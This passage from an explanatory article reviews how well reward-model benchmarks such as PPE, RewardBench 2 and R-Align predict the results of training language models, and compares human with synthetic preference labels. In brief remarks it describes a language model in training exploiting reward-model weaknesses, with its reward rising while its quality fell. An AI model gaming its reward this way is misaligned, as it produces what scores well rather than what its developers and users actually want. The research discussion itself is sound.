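| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
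| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The differences are modest. The 44-point gap between the best and worst of these models means that voters would prefer the best one about 56% of the time, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The original Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement.

### What predicted the votes

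Accuracy on the human pairs was the best predictor of the final result, with a correlation of 0.77. The metrics based on ranking chatbots had almost no predictive power. Skywork Gemma, for example, matched the voters' ranking of the 20 chatbots better than any other reward model in the table, but it had the lowest accuracy, and training with it produced one of the weakest models. Errors on individual replies largely cancel out when a reward model ranks chatbots over thousands of comparisons, but training uses the individual choices. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the same work, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing chatbots.

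A reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the result slightly better, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers think this is because a language model in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the result. The comparison is a little unfair to RewardBench because the researchers had picked reward models that already scored well on it, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to see.

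The 0.77 correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and it does not account for 0.77 coming from the best of many metrics. Estimating the correlation to within 0.1 would require about 65 reward models.

The correlation can also depend largely on a few reward models. On hard prompts, the accuracies and Arena scores in the table have a correlation of 0.71. It falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which some of PPE's authors helped to build.

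### Pairs that a reward model would not meet in use

Frick and colleagues built PPE from votes and checkable answers because they object to two common ways of making preference pairs. In one, a language model labels the pairs and people verify the labels. Frick and colleagues argue that this can carry the model's preferences into the benchmark, which fits the evidence on anchoring.

Some benchmarks create the worse response by damaging a good one or by changing the prompt to force an error. The resulting mistakes may differ from those that models make on their own. During training, a reward model compares responses that the same language model wrote without planted errors, and these often differ only slightly. A rater can confirm that a planted error makes a response worse, but that doesn't show whether the reward model would detect a natural one.

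PPE doesn't test this objection separately, but *RewardBench 2* has some evidence for it. Its developers built versions of their factuality section in which the wrong answers were natural mistakes, mistakes a model had been told to make, or a mixture. The natural mistakes were the hardest for reward models, which suggests that deliberate mistakes are easier to recognise. The final benchmark still uses both kinds, because natural mistakes alone would have left too few items.

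The objection applies to many of the datasets with high human agreement. In most GENIES pairs, for instance, one response fails badly. Such failures would be rare when a reward model compares several attempts by a competent model.

### Choosing a response and training on the choice

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. A language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. This resembles the benchmark task, so benchmark scores should predict the results well. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven test sets, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and average result. *RM-Bench* (2024) had already reported a similar relationship for maths and code.

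The results of training were much harder to predict. The developers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the language model keeps writing new responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Average test result after PPO |
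|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the language model, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on a different model, or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and the quality of the language model trained with it. Without the three bad reward models, which were trained on reversed labels, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark could identify a terrible reward model, but among the 14 decent ones, those with higher scores tended to train worse language models.

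Most of this reversal comes from the last row. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was built on a Llama model outside the Tulu family. It was also the best at picking responses, yet training with it raised the language model's average by only 0.4 points. Among the nine related reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the result of training. The developers say a good score is necessary for training but doesn't guarantee good results, and they advise readers to copy a top reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself. They found the same pattern with PPE, RM-Bench and the original RewardBench.

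### The same score with opposite results

Two reward models can also have the same accuracy for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two that explain their choices in writing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But a small model trained with Qwen3-14B as its reward model kept improving, while the same small model trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

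The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro check the explanations. On pairs from HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. An unsound reason for preferring a comforting reply might be that it has bullet points. A language model trained on such judgements could learn to add bullet points.

Lai and colleagues report that accuracy correlated only weakly with training results (0.22 to 0.38), while a score that also required a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures appear to rest on seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, affects them heavily. The published results for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons probably helps, but the failed training run with RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference between the two scores.

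Some errors may even be useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified version of training in which the push on a response's underlying score, from which its probability is calculated, is

push = probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the average reward is 0.2. A mediocre response with a reward of 0.5 comes up 30% of the time, and an excellent one with a reward of 1 comes up 1% of the time. The mediocre response gets a push of 0.09 and the excellent one only 0.008, so training at first mostly makes the mediocre response more likely and can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score would prevent this stall, although the low score would count as a mistake on a benchmark. Errors on responses that the language model almost never writes have little effect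 on training, good or bad.

This would explain why the same reward model can work well with one language model and badly with another. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that weight errors by their likely harm. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. In their experiments, accuracy on prompts similar to the training prompts was far more informative than accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, which was negatively correlated with the gains from training.

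### Human and synthetic pairs at the same price

Researchers can also test how useful a preference dataset is by training on it. Banerjee and colleagues did this for the 105,000 synthetic pairs of chatbot replies described at the start, and for a similar set of summaries. They compared human and synthetic data at equal budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000. At their estimated prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs of chatbot replies.

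The researchers first trained three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to imitate the preferred responses. They then trained the models on the preference pairs with DPO. For 2,048 test prompts, a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers that people had preferred.

Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every shared budget. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which results levelled off or fell. On chatbot replies, $13,000 of human data from HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched the best synthetic result. Mixing the two didn't help. For Llama on summaries, the best win rate was 72% with synthetic data alone and 59% with human data alone, but only 52% to 56% with mixtures.

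These win rates depend on the judge, which the researchers checked on 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with the two authors who served as raters on 72% and 76% of the chatbot comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of the summaries. The two authors agreed with each other about as often. With only 50 comparisons per task, these rates are imprecise, and the 95% Wilson interval for the 72% figure runs from 58% to 83%.

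Random errors by the judge would mostly pull win rates towards 50% without changing which dataset came out ahead. A bias shared by the judge and the model that labelled the synthetic pairs would be more serious, because it would favour the synthetic data. A shared bias towards longer answers is unlikely to explain the result, since models trained on synthetic chatbot data averaged 82 tokens per answer, compared with 288 after training on HelpSteer3.

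### Whether label agreement predicts usefulness

Banerjee and colleagues didn't compare the synthetic training labels with human choices, so their study can't show whether more accurate labels would have trained better models. They report only that the labelling model's repeated votes matched its majority vote 92% of the time on chatbot replies and 88% on summaries.

The labels may not be the main reason the synthetic data worked. The trained models first imitated tens of thousands of answers from an already competent assistant, which could have helped even if the labels were random. Training on the same pairs with shuffled labels would show how much the labels contributed.

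Human labels didn't reliably help either. Every model trained on the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes performed worse than its untrained baseline. That dataset also supplied the worst-performing labels in the GENIES audit. The labels may not be the only cause, because the responses were forum comments rather than assistant replies.

The most direct evidence comes from *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), which trained simulated robots to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and a program labelled the same pairs using the task's official scoring rule. After the first round of labels, the robots trained on human labels did better on all three tasks. On walking, they reached 87% of the reference performance, compared with 69% for those trained on the program's labels. This is surprising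 because performance was scored with the same official rule, which the human labels sometimes contradicted. By the end of training, the robots trained on the program's labels did better, probably because people struggled to tell good movements apart. Using only pairs on which people strongly agreed made no meaningful difference.

Results from language models are mixed. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong models trained on a weak model's labels sometimes did as well as or better than those trained on human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), however, reports that carefully verified labels substantially improved reward models. One improvement to its labelling process raised agreement with human-verified labels from 87% to 93% on objective pairs and from 77% to 84% on subjective ones. But the paper measured the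 benefit on reward-model benchmarks, which don't reliably predict training results.

Human raters largely confirmed the labels in *Personalized RewardBench*, but the benchmark's rankings of reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Rival benchmarks had lower correlations on both. The labels are therefore unlikely to be the main problem, and improving them further would probably not raise the correlations much.

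To isolate the effect of label accuracy, researchers would need to keep the prompts and responses fixed, create several sets of labels with different rates of human agreement, and train the same model on each.

### Voters as the final test

Training results can also mislead, because someone still has to decide which trained model is better. Arena voters supplied both PPE's preference labels and the final votes on the trained models, so the correlation of 0.77 may partly reflect tastes, good or bad, that both groups of voters share.

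Length is an obvious candidate. PPE includes a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours longer responses. It matched 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts, a higher share than three of the nine reward models used in training did, but it picked the correct response only 46% of the time on questions with checkable answers. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final Arena scores for style, the correlations for the human-preference metrics fell slightly, while those for the checkable answers stayed the same.

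*RewardBench 2* and *R-Align* measure trained models mostly on test sets instead of using voters. This reduces the influence of personal taste, but a model can improve at maths and instruction-following while becoming less pleasant or less useful to talk to. Test sets and voters could therefore rank reward models differently.

Cost limits all of these studies. Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models because each one required a full training run and thousands of votes. They also used only one base model and one training method, and caution that PPO might require different qualities in a reward model. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours, even though they trained only small models and had a language model do the judging. A developer who can afford only a few runs will probably learn more from testing two or three promising reward models on their own language model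 and prompts than from a correlation measured on someone else's.
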